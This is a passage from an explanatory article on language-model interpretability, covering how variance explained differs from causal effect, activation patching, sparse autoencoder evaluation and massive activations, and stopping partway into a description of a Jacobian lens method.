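# When simple structure in a model's activations does not explain its behavior

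## What it means to explain an activation change and to explain a behavior

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. For language models, most of this work studies the numbers the model computes internally. A model turns each token of its input (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers, updates that list at each layer, and uses the final version to predict the next token. Researchers compare these lists between inputs, or before and after a round of training, and often find that the difference has a simple structure. For example, most of it may lie along a single line, within a few dimensions, or in a small set of recurring patterns.

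A simple structure in how a model's activations change sometimes also explains how its behavior changes. In other cases, the structure accounts for nearly all of the numerical change in the activations but very little of the change in behavior. The reverse also happens, when a small part of the numerical change controls most of the output. Telling these cases apart requires measuring the activations and the behavior separately. Both measurements usually come out as percentages, so they are easy to confuse.

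### Activations and the residual stream

An activation is the vector that a model computes at one layer and one token position. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers, which move information between token positions, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) gave the usual account of how information passes between these layers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding. Every layer takes a linear projection of the stream as input, computes a result and adds it back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and everything earlier layers have added. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones,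 which is enough for layers to pass different information through different subspaces (flat slices through the origin, such as lines or planes).

The coordinate axes of this space have no special status, since the model would behave exactly the same if we rotated the whole space along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it. A meaningful quantity therefore need not correspond to a single coordinate, and researchers look for directions instead.

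*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short technical note, explains why adding a vector v to the stream at a middle layer does not simply add v to the state some layers later, despite the stream's additive structure. Every MLP and attention layer above the edit receives a different input and returns a different output, and the normalization steps between them are also nonlinear. The note recommends judging methods that add vectors by their empirical results rather than inferring from the architecture that they should work.

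### Directions, low rank and sparse features

A direction is a unit vector v in activation space. The dot product v·h measures how far an activation h extends along it. The idea that a direction can carry a concept goes back to word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if one fixed vector encoded gender. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) traces how this idea grew into a general hypothesis about neural networks and how loosely people use it. The strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a linear direction, has counterexamples. Language models represent the days of the week on a circle, and the numbers in two-digit addition on a spiral. The weak version, that at least some features are directions, has plenty of support and is very hard to refute.

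The survey takes a more useful three-part version of the hypothesis from a 2024 paper by Park and colleagues. The hypothesis can mean that the differences between pairs of inputs that differ in one concept all lie in a shared subspace, that a linear probe (a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations) can measure the concept, or that adding a vector can change it. Park and colleagues proved that the three meanings coincide under a suitable choice of inner product, but their proof covers only the last layer, just before the model converts its state into token scores. At the middle layers, where most interpretability work takes place, evidence for one meaning does not automatically count for the others, which matters for much of the later literature.

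One kind of simple structure is low rank. A set of activations, or of changes in activations, is low-rank when it lies almost entirely in a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the full space. The standard tool for finding such a subspace is principal component analysis. The first principal component is the direction along which the data spread most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining spread perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

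Sparse structure is looser than low-rank structure. Each activation uses only a few directions from a large dictionary, but the dictionary may span the entire space, so a collection of sparse activations can be far from low-rank. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns such a dictionary by reconstructing each activation from a few learned features, called latents.

### Variance explained

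Suppose some simple structure yields an approximation ĥ for each activation h. The approximation might be the projection onto three principal components, or the output of a sparse autoencoder. Write μ for the average activation and E for an average over inputs. Then

variance explained = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − μ‖²

A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that ĥ does no better than always guessing the average. Statisticians call this ratio R², and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use it for single features in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

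For a single change Δ, such as the difference between a model's activations on two prompts, the counterpart to variance explained is the share of squared length, ‖PΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖², where P is projection onto the proposed direction or subspace. The two measures can differ greatly. If fine-tuning added the same vector to every activation, one direction would account for 100% of the squared length of the changes, but the changes would have no variance because they would all equal their average. A reported percentage therefore means little unless its author says whether they subtracted the average first.

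Squaring also makes the unexplained part of a change look smaller. If a direction accounts for 99% of the change's squared length, the remainder is still a tenth as long as the original change, because the square root of 0.01 is 0.1.

Neither formula contains a term for what later layers do with the activation. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) showed early on why this matters, using BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, all small by present standards. They found that between one and five of the 768 coordinates, which had unusually high variance and values far from zero, dominated the usual measures of similarity between activations. In two layers of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed more than 99% of the expected cosine similarity between random tokens. They also set each coordinate to zero in turn and measured how much the model's predicted word distribution changed.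 The coordinates that dominated similarity did not dominate the predictions, though the mismatch was milder in BERT's last layer. Five years later, Shi and colleagues draw the same distinction from work on newer models, writing that a high-variance direction can have a small behavioral effect and that a lower-variance component can matter more.

### Ablation, steering and patching

To explain a behavior, one has to change something and observe the output. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal to illustrate which claims each kind of evidence supports. If a probe predicts from some layer whether a model will refuse a request, a researcher can claim that refusal is decodable there. The probe does not show that the layer causes refusal, since an earlier layer might encode another concept that affects both. If editing the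 layer changes the refusal rate, a researcher can claim that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism.

Nearly all edits to activations are of three kinds, including ablation and steering. Ablation removes something from the activation. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe two common ways to remove a whole component: overwriting it with zeros or with its average over a dataset. They consider the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. To remove only a direction or subspace, one subtracts the activation's projection onto it. Steering adds a vector to the activation. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) uses both addition and subtraction. It adds directions to test whether they are sufficient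 to induce a behavior, and subtracts them to get evidence on whether they are necessary for it.

Patching replaces an activation, or part of one, with its value from a run on another input. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a model completes the prompt "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter saves the activations from "The Louvre is in", runs the Colosseum prompt again with some of its activations replaced by the saved ones, and checks how far the output moves from Rome toward Paris. This shift is usually measured by the logit difference, the gap between the raw scores the model gives the two answers. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, the edit changes only what depends on the landmark.

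| Edit | Activation after the edit | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Directional ablation | h − Ph | Is the structure necessary for the behavior? |
| Steering | h + αv, with strength α | Is the direction sufficient to produce the behavior? |
| Subspace patching | h_base + P(h_source − h_base) | How much of the difference between two inputs does the structure transfer? |
| Whole-state patching | h_source | How much of that difference does the entire activation transfer? |

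*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proposes whole-state patching as the reference for all other edits at the same site because it doesn't require choosing or training a direction.

Patching can test either sufficiency or necessity, depending on its direction. Copying activations from a prompt that shows the behavior into one that does not tests whether those activations are sufficient to restore it. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the original activations were necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests are not symmetric, and two simple logic circuits show why. If an output needs both A and B, restoring A alone does not restore the output, but breaking A alone destroys it. If either A or B is enough, restoring A alone restores the output, but breaking A alone has no effect.

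Trained models contain both patterns. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) looked for the attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention layer) that vision-language models use to predict directional relations. Ablating a small set of heads removed at least 90% of the effect on the logit difference, so that set was necessary. But no small set was sufficient, as sufficiency stayed at zero for most circuit sizes and rose only once the circuit included nearly all the heads.

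Redundancy causes the opposite problem. *Many Are My Names* (2026) studies the sparse-autoencoder features behind a model's assistant persona. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed a behavior known to be tied to it. The model picks up the same information at several tokens, so it can derive at one position what an experimenter has deleted at another. A null result from ablation is therefore weak evidence that a structure plays no role. The paper uses steering instead, but notes that a strong push moves the activation away from anything the model normally computes. Steering can show that a model responds to a direction even if the model makes little use of that direction on ordinary inputs.

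### The causal fraction

To compare a behavioral effect with variance explained, we need to express the effect as a fraction too. We define the causal fraction as the effect of intervening on a structure divided by a stated reference effect. It has two forms.

The ablation form measures how much of a behavior disappears. With B for the strength or frequency of the behavior,

causal fraction (ablation) = (B_intact − B_ablated) / (B_intact − B_reference)

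where B_reference is the level that would count as losing all of it, often zero. When ablating a direction cuts a behavior from 21 responses in 50 to 9, as in one test in *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), the fraction is 12/21, or 57%.

The transfer form measures how far a patch carries the output from one input's value toward another's. With z for the output measure, such as a logit difference,

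causal fraction (transfer) = (z_patched − z_base) / (z_source − z_base)

*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) uses a quantity of this kind, called recovery. A recovery of 1 means the patched part carries the entire distinction between two inputs, and 0 means it carries none. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, apply the same logic to accuracy. They gave Llama-3-8B prompts with worked examples of a relation, and spoiled the examples in a second set of prompts. They then patched a subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions, out of 4,096, from the good prompts into the spoiled ones. This restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while patching all the remaining dimensions restored none.

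Tanyel and Ayvaz distinguish two possible denominators for the transfer form. The total effect T is the change in output when the whole input changes. The effect G is the change in output from patching the whole state at a given site. The two are equal wherever every difference between the inputs has to pass through the site to reach the output, for instance at the last layer's final position. Elsewhere they can differ greatly. In one of their examples, two movie reviews differ in two words, and patching the activation at either word alone, early in the network, moves the answer only about half as far as patching the whole layer. Suppose a direction at one of those words moved the answer by a quarter of T. Its causal fraction would be 25% measured against T and about 50% measured against G. Both figures are correct, because the first is the direction's share of the whole behavioral difference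 and the second is its share of what passes through that one position.

The ablation form has the same weakness. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-examined the well-known GPT-2 circuit that picks the correct name to finish a sentence about two people. The share of performance credited to the circuit depended on whether the experimenters replaced the removed activations with averages or with values from another prompt, and on whether they ablated components or the connections between them. Shi and colleagues similarly complain that sparse autoencoder scores can't be compared directly across groups, because some normalize by zero ablation and others by mean ablation.

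The measured effect of a patch also depends on the choice of output measure. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, varied both the output measure and the method of corrupting the prompt, and found that these choices could lead to quite different conclusions about which parts of a model matter. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a component's patching effect as a random variable that depends on the input and on the prompt that supplies the replacement values. On that view, a causal fraction describes a component on a particular set of prompts, and it is a mistake to quote the fraction without them.

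### An example with two coordinates

The difference between the two kinds of explanation needs no neural network. Take an activation with just two independent coordinates, x₁ with variance 99 and x₂ with variance 1, both averaging zero. Let the output be

y = 0.01·x₁ + x₂

The first principal component is the x₁ axis, which explains 99% of the variance of the activations, so a plot of the data looks one-dimensional. The variance of the output is 0.01² × 99 + 1 = 1.0099, and x₁ contributes only 0.0099 of that, just under 1%. Fixing x₁ at its average therefore leaves the output's variance almost unchanged, while fixing x₂ removes about 99% of it.

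Now shift the activation by (10, 1), as a change of prompt or a round of fine-tuning might. The squared length of the shift is 101, of which 100 lies on the first axis, so that axis again accounts for 99% of the change. The output moves by 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. Patching only the first coordinate transfers 0.1 of this, a causal fraction of about 9%, and patching only the second transfers the other 91%. (The share is 9% here and was 1% before because variance squares each contribution and a plain difference does not. Even two honest measures of behavior need not agree.)

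A causal fraction can also be below 0 or above 100%. If the shift had been (10, −0.05), the output would have moved by 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05. Patching the first coordinate alone would have moved it by 0.1, a causal fraction of 200%.

If the activations stay the same but the output rule changes to y = x₁ + x₂, the first coordinate supplies 99% of the output's variance, and 10 of the 11 units by which the output moves under the shift (10, 1). The one-dimensional summary is now a good account of the behavior. Because the activations are identical in both cases, studying them alone could not distinguish the two.

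In the toy case, we can tell whether a simple description of activations supports a claim about behavior by looking at the two weights in the output rule. A language model has no such short rule to inspect. Many nonlinear layers lie between a middle-layer activation and the next word, and researchers have to intervene to find out how strongly those layers respond to a given direction.

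## Sparse autoencoders that reconstruct nearly all the variance

Researchers usually evaluate sparse autoencoders by the fraction of variance they explain, which can exceed 99%. Both this measure and the standard training procedure use only the activations at one layer, so they don't account for how later layers respond to those activations.

### Training on squared error

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder multiplies the activation h by a matrix, adds a bias and sets negative results to zero, which gives one number z_j for each latent. The decoder has a fixed direction d_j for each latent and adds the active ones together:

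ĥ = b + Σ_j z_j d_j

Here b is a learned offset. The dictionary usually has many more latents than the activation has dimensions, so copying the activation would be trivial if every latent could be active at once. Something has to keep most of them at zero. The older design does this with a penalty, minimizing

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_j z_j

The penalty also shrinks the latents that stay active, so reconstructions are too small. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) replaces the penalty with a hard limit on the number of active latents. Its TopK encoder keeps the k largest values of z and zeroes the rest, so the training loss is just the squared error.

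Squared error adds up over perpendicular directions. Let σ_i² be the variance of the activations along the i-th of a full set of perpendicular axes, and f_i the fraction of that variance the dictionary misses. The average error is

E‖h − ĥ‖² = Σ_i f_i σ_i²

Missing 1% of the variance along an axis with variance 10,000 adds as much to a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error as missing all of the variance along an axis with variance 100. The reconstruction loss therefore weights the two errors equally, even if the model's output depends only on the second axis.

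### Massive activations

In the middle layers of many language models, one axis accounts for nearly all the variance because of massive activations. On a few tokens, often including the first, a few coordinates of the residual stream take values several orders of magnitude larger than normal. These coordinates spike together in almost fixed ratios, so the spikes lie close to a single line.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces the spikes through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks (a block is a single attention layer or MLP) write the extreme values into the stream. The spikes persist because later blocks only add to the stream, and their additions to these coordinates are typically a hundred to a thousand times smaller. Near the end, one or a few blocks cancel the spikes by adding similar values with the opposite sign. In Qwen2.5-7B,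 which has 56 blocks, blocks 8 and 10 create the spikes and blocks 54 and 55 remove them. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) narrows the origin to one layer, where massive activations emerge abruptly, and *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a single coordinate of that layer's MLP input controls whether they appear.

The spikes have a function. Each block first divides its input vector by the vector's length. When a few coordinates are enormous, this shrinks the others to almost zero, so the block receives nearly the same input whatever the text. Sun and colleagues describe these near-constant vectors as implicit parameters of the model. Attention heads use them to form attention sinks, tokens that attract a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. Since a head's attention weights must sum to one, putting most of the weight on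 a sink reduces how much information the head takes from other tokens. The sinks also bias some heads toward nearby words.

By changing the architecture and training, Sun and colleagues could suppress either massive activations or attention sinks without making the model worse at predicting text. So a language model can do without massive activations, but deleting them from a model that learned to use them may still harm it.

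### 99.96% explained, a third of the rest missing

Delisle and Tan (2026) measured how the spikes affect dictionary scores in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layers of ten models, from a 70-million-parameter Pythia to Llama-3.1-70B. Most of the dictionaries had four times as many latents as the activation had dimensions, with at most 64 latents active at once. The first principal component (PC1) accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the activation variance.

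They then scored the reconstruction separately along PC1 and in all the directions perpendicular to it, whose variance they call content variance. If w₁ is PC1's share of the variance, the sum over axes becomes

unexplained (total) = w₁ × unexplained (PC1) + (1 − w₁) × unexplained (content)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the first principal component (PC1) accounts for 99.888% of the variance, which leaves 0.112% for everything else. The sparse autoencoder reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly but misses 33% of the remaining variance. That 33% is only 0.037% of the total variance, so the overall score is 99.96% explained. The fraction of variance missed outside PC1 is about 890 times the fraction missed overall, almost entirely because so little of the variance lies outside PC1.

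| Model | PC1's share of variance | Total variance explained | Content variance missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 25.5% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 98.7% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.3% | 20.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 21.7% |

Total variance explained can't be used to compare dictionaries across these models. Qwen's dictionary has the best total score but the worst content score. Gemma-2-9B's has the lowest total score but captures more of the content than Llama's or Qwen's.

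Delisle and Tan tested how much of each model's behavior the dictionaries preserve by replacing the model's activations with the reconstructions and measuring the rise in cross-entropy, the model's average loss in predicting the next token. The Llama-3.1-8B and Pythia-6.9B dictionaries miss similar shares of the content variance, 26% and 28%, but the loss rises by 0.09 nats (units based on natural logarithms) in Llama and 0.24 in Pythia.

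### Ablation rankings that change with the random seed

Researchers also rank latents by ablation, setting one latent to zero and recording how much the loss rises. This measures an effect on behavior directly, but massive activations distort it too. Delisle and Tan trained each dictionary several times from different random starts and counted a latent as recurring if another run produced a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. In GPT-2, the latents with the largest ablation effects recurred less often than latents chosen at random, although one would expect the latents that matter most to the model to recur most often. About 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random latents.

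The explanation is that a TopK dictionary can rebuild PC1 in many ways. It could use a single latent pointing along PC1, or two latents tilted to opposite sides of PC1 so that their sideways components cancel. Both solutions have the same training loss, and there are infinitely many two-latent solutions. In practice, each dictionary rebuilds PC1 from between 38 and 106 latents that are partly aligned with it, about 1% of those in use. Their directions depend on the random initialization.

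This cancellation makes single-latent ablation misleading, because removing one latent can increase the reconstruction error more than removing both. Suppose the PC1 part of an activation has length 1, and two latents rebuild it, each with 4% of its squared length along PC1. Each latent must then be active at strength 2.5, since √0.04 = 0.2 and 2 × 2.5 × 0.2 = 1. Removing both loses exactly the PC1 part, for a squared error of 1. Removing only one leaves the other's component perpendicular to PC1 uncancelled, and the squared error is 2.5² = 6.25.

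Delisle and Tan tested this by splitting each latent's contribution into a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it. For each part, they removed it from the top 50 latents in Qwen-2.5-7B one at a time and added up the increases in loss, then removed it from all 50 at once.

| Part removed from Qwen's top 50 latents | One latent at a time, summed | All 50 together |
|---|---|---|
| Whole contribution | 5.50 nats | 5.65 nats |
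| Part along PC1 only | 0.28 nats | 4.43 nats |
| Sideways part only | 5.07 nats | 1.98 nats |

The model depends heavily on PC1, although the first column suggests otherwise. In the second column, removing these latents' PC1 parts adds 4.4 nats to the unedited model's loss of only about 2.5. Delisle and Tan also cite a 2024 study by Yu and colleagues, who found that removing individual weights that generate massive activations can severely degrade a language model. However, the ablation scores of individual latents mostly measure broken cancellations.

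Part of the instability comes from replacing a latent's active values with zero. When Delisle and Tan instead replaced them with other active values of the same latent and left the dictionary unchanged, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 latents recurred. In Pythia-1.4B only 27.5% did, so this gentler ablation does not solve the problem in every model.

### Bypassing the first component

On massive-activation tokens, a standard dictionary uses about 63 of its 64 active latents on PC1-aligned directions. To avoid this, Delisle and Tan subtract each activation's projection onto PC1, train the dictionary on what is left, and add the exact projection back before the activation returns to the model. This keeps the attention sinks working and lets the dictionary use all its latents on the rest of the activation.

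In the models with unstable rankings, the share of the top 50 latents that recur rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the content variance missed fell from 33% to 22%, and the loss added by using the reconstruction fell from 0.115 to 0.065 nats, but total variance explained rose only from 99.963% to 99.976%. Gains in the other models were smaller, with content error falling by 0.8% to 4.9% of its former value.

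Two easier changes fix only the ranking. Excluding PC1-aligned latents from the ranking requires no retraining and makes 77.5% to 96% of the top 50 recur. Adding a small penalty on large latent activations also works, because tilted latents need larger activations than aligned ones to rebuild the same vector. On GPT-2, the penalty raised recurrence from 6.4% to 94.9% and changed the reconstruction error by less than 1%. Dictionaries trained with the older penalty rather than TopK had stable top latents in every model tested.

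It is less clear how far the corrected rankings help explain behavior. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are" by copying the values of five top-ranked latents from a sentence whose subject was plural instead of singular, or vice versa. An edit counted as a success only if a control edit, copied from a sentence in which a different noun had changed, left the verb unchanged. Edits to latents from the original rankings never succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. With bypass, the success rates rose to 7.1%, 37.5% and 2.0%, respectively. The corrected rankings therefore picked more useful latents in these models, but edits in Qwen still almost always failed. In Gemma-2-2B, which has a weaker PC1, about 64% of edits succeeded with or without the correction.

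The size of the distortion also depends on the layer and on how researchers prepare the data. At Pythia-1.4B's last layer, PC1 has only 11% of the variance, and the top latents are stable without any fix. Excluding the first token cuts PC1's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but leaves it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Publicly released dictionaries also differ. In Google's Gemma Scope 2, the unexplained share of the variance outside PC1 is typically about twice the unexplained share of the total variance. In Qwen Scope, it is about 99 times as large on raw activations. Most of that gap disappears when the roughly 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths are discarded. Qwen Scope's developers also discarded activations with extreme lengths during training, but they do not specify their cutoff.

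### Training on the model's output

Two years earlier, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, had objected to using squared error. Their end-to-end dictionaries have the same encoder and decoder as a standard sparse autoencoder but a different loss. To compute it, they insert the reconstruction into the frozen language model, run the remaining layers, and measure how far the resulting next-token distribution is from the original one, using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Training minimizes this divergence and the usual sparsity penalty, but not the error in the activations.

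A dictionary trained this way can match the model's output through different computations in the later layers. The reconstructions produced quite different activations in those layers, and dictionaries from different random starts learned different features. Braun and colleagues therefore also trained a variant that penalizes errors in the activations at all later layers, though not at the layer where the dictionary sits. At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, a standard dictionary needed about 69 active latents per token to keep the rise in loss to 0.145 nats. The variant needed about 37 for a slightly smaller rise, but took two to three and a half times as long to train.

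The clearest difference was at layer 10. When Braun and colleagues mapped the learned directions, they found a cluster with 593 latents from the standard dictionary and 2 from the variant. The latents had no common meaning, but they all pointed partly away from the first principal component, which was almost exactly the direction of the huge activations at the first token. To test whether the model used this direction at later tokens, the team replaced each later token's value along it with a value from another text. This changed the output distribution by a KL divergence of only 0.01, less than for any other direction among the top 30 principal components.

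So changing the highest-variance direction had little effect after the first token, yet the standard dictionary had hundreds of latents close to it. The end-to-end variant reconstructed the direction almost perfectly at the first token, with a correlation of 0.996 between original and reconstructed values, but the correlation was 0.26 at other positions. End-to-end training had preserved the component where the massive activation occurs, but not where changing it had little effect. Delisle and Tan's work on larger models has since linked this kind of distortion to massive activations more generally. Their remedy keeps squared-error training, which takes less compute than end-to-end training, and handles the one dominant direction separately.

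### A loss measured in training compute

Braun and colleagues worked with small models, but Gao and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations. They evaluated it partly by measuring GPT-4's loss when the autoencoder's reconstructions replaced the original activations.

A common way to report such a loss is to compare it with the damage from zeroing the activations:

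loss recovered = (L_zero − L_reconstructed) / (L_zero − L_original)

This measure is a causal fraction with zero ablation as its reference effect. The GPT-4 dictionary scored 98.2% on it. However, zeroing the residual stream destroys the model's predictions, so the denominator is huge and even a poor reconstruction gets a high score.

Gao and colleagues proposed measuring a reconstruction by the pretraining compute needed to train a language model to the same loss. With the same reconstruction inserted, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Loss falls slowly as training compute grows, so a rise in loss that looks small next to the rise from zero ablation can be equivalent to losing most of the training compute.

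The 10% figure measures compute, not the share of behavior explained. It doesn't show whether the lost compute corresponds to rare facts, difficult reasoning or slightly less precise predictions everywhere. It also comes from only one dictionary, trained in 2024. Massive activations are probably not the main reason for the gap, because Gao and colleagues rescaled every activation to the same length before training. When Delisle and Tan examined OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, which use the same rescaling, the error outside PC1 was only 1.03 times the total error in the rescaled space, compared with 10.9 times in the original space.

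Later papers still use the zero-ablation score. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a dictionary for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct that scores 0.99 and raises the loss by 0.07 nats. Delisle and Tan instead report the rise in loss in nats, which at least does not depend on how much zeroing the activations raises the loss.

### What the reconstruction error contains

Much of a dictionary's reconstruction error can be predicted linearly from the original activation h, according to Delisle and Tan's summary of 2025 work by Engels and colleagues. A fixed matrix applied to h can therefore estimate a good part of what the dictionary will get wrong. This suggests that the error is not random noise. If it were, more latents would not help and the error would need no explanation.

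Engels and colleagues also studied how the error falls as dictionaries grow. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues report their fit for the fraction of variance unexplained by a dictionary of n latents:

0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317)

By this formula, a dictionary of 16,384 latents leaves about 31% of the variance unexplained, and one of a million leaves about 22%. The second term goes to zero as n grows, but the first is constant, which suggests that about 19% would remain however large the dictionary. One proposed reason is that activations contain a dense component, spread over many dimensions, which no small set of active latents can reproduce. Gao and colleagues also needed a constant term to fit their scaling results, and suggested unstructured noise as one possible source. Both constants are extrapolations for a particular training method, and a different kind of dictionary might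 leave less variance unexplained.

The reconstruction error can also matter for behavior. Shi and colleagues describe a study in which Marks and colleagues traced how sparse-autoencoder latents in Pythia-70M produce subject–verb agreement, treating each autoencoder's error as another component of the circuit. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so the interpretable latents depended on error components that had not been interpreted.

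Zeng and colleagues trained ScopeSAE, a single TopK dictionary, on activations from a layer chosen separately for each token. They chose the layer where, by a first-order estimate, the activation contributes most to the probability of the next token. To split the reconstruction error by its effect on prediction, they computed the gradient of the next token's log-probability with respect to each token's activation, which is the direction in which a small change would raise that probability fastest. They then divided the error into a part along this gradient and a part perpendicular to it, and added each back in turn.

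| Activation given to the model | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction alone | 3.778 |
| Reconstruction plus the error along the gradient | 3.667 |
| Reconstruction plus the perpendicular error | 4.108 |

The average cosine between the error and the gradient was about 0.01, and a cosine of 0.01 means that 0.01% of the squared length lies along the gradient. Restoring this sliver changed the loss by 0.11 nats, a third as much as restoring all the rest. (The next section turns to J-space, a set of directions that also comes from the output's sensitivity to activations.)

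Restoring the perpendicular part made the predictions worse. The model predicted the next token better from ScopeSAE's reconstructions than from its own activations, by 0.20 nats, even though the reconstructions had nearly twice the squared error of those from a standard TopK dictionary. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the dictionary filters out material irrelevant to the prediction. The result held when they chose the layer using the model's own top guess instead of the correct next token.

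However, a reconstruction that lowers the model's loss does not obviously succeed in explaining the model. ScopeSAE moved the output distribution about four and a half times as far from the original, in KL divergence, as the TopK dictionary did. When Zeng and colleagues retrained the decoder to match the original distribution more closely, the loss rose to 0.07 nats above the unedited model's. The perpendicular error also affected the output, since restoring it changed the loss by 0.33 nats. The error was too large for the gradient to predict its effect, because a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes.

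### Dictionaries with random directions

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding the features the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this first on artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation a weighted sum of about 20 of them. Some directions appeared often and most appeared rarely, as features do in real text. They gave the autoencoders the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. Four common designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all from the most frequent ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

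When every direction was equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, a closely related design, explained 67% of the variance but found only 3 of the 3,200 directions. The failure is therefore not universal, but variance explained is a poor indicator of it. Real features, unlike these directions, are also correlated with one another, which Korznikov and colleagues expect to make recovery harder.

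There is no list of a real model's true features to check a dictionary against, so Korznikov and colleagues tested whether learning the directions improves a dictionary's scores at all. They worked mainly with layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They trained some dictionaries with decoder directions fixed at random values, and others with a frozen random encoder. A third, "soft-frozen" kind let the decoder directions move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

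The soft-frozen dictionaries came close to fully trained ones on every standard test. With 160 active latents, a soft-frozen dictionary explained 79% of the variance, and its trained counterpart explained 85%. In an automated test of interpretability, one language model describes a latent and a second uses the description to predict when the latent is active. The soft-frozen dictionary scored 0.88 on this test and the trained one 0.90. On causal editing, the soft-frozen dictionary scored 0.73 and the trained one 0.72. This test transfers latents from, for example, "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks that the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

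These results are weaker evidence for random features than they first appear. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have 36% of its squared length in a learned direction. When the decoder was completely frozen and only the encoder was trained, variance explained fell to 58% and the causal editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62. Shi and colleagues add that at the other two sites tested, one in Gemma and one in Llama-3-8B, trained and control dictionaries all scored near 0.5 on causal editing, so the comparison there is not very informative. The controls do show that a dictionary can get a respectable score on these tests with surprisingly little learning of directions.

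A more specific causal test separates trained dictionaries from random ones more clearly. Makelov and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, used the GPT-2 name-picking circuit described earlier. They patched in an activation from a prompt with different names, recorded how the output changed, and then tried to reproduce that change by editing only a limited number of latents. Dictionaries with decoders frozen at random values did much worse than trained ones.

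## A small part of a concept's representation that controls what the model reports

A sparse autoencoder learns directions that reconstruct a model's activations well, whether or not they affect its output. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that instead picks directions by their effect on the output, however little of the variance they account for. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they applied it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and split the model's representation of a concept into two parts. The part with 6–7% of the variance could make the model name the concept, while the part with the other 93% almost never could.

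### The Jacobian lens

The method, called the Jacobian lens, starts from a small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final residual stream at that position and later ones. If the change is small enough, its effect is approximately linear, and a matrix of derivatives (a Jacobian) describes it.

A Jacobian from one prompt mixes two things: a direction's general tendency to make the model say some word, and the particular use that this prompt makes of the direction. To isolate the general tendency, Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobians over source positions t, over the same and later positions t′, and over 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text. This gives one matrix per layer:

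J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

To produce token scores, the model multiplies its final state by an unembedding matrix, which has one row u_w for each token w in the vocabulary. Combining this row with the averaged Jacobian gives one vector per token:

v_w = J_ℓᵀ u_w

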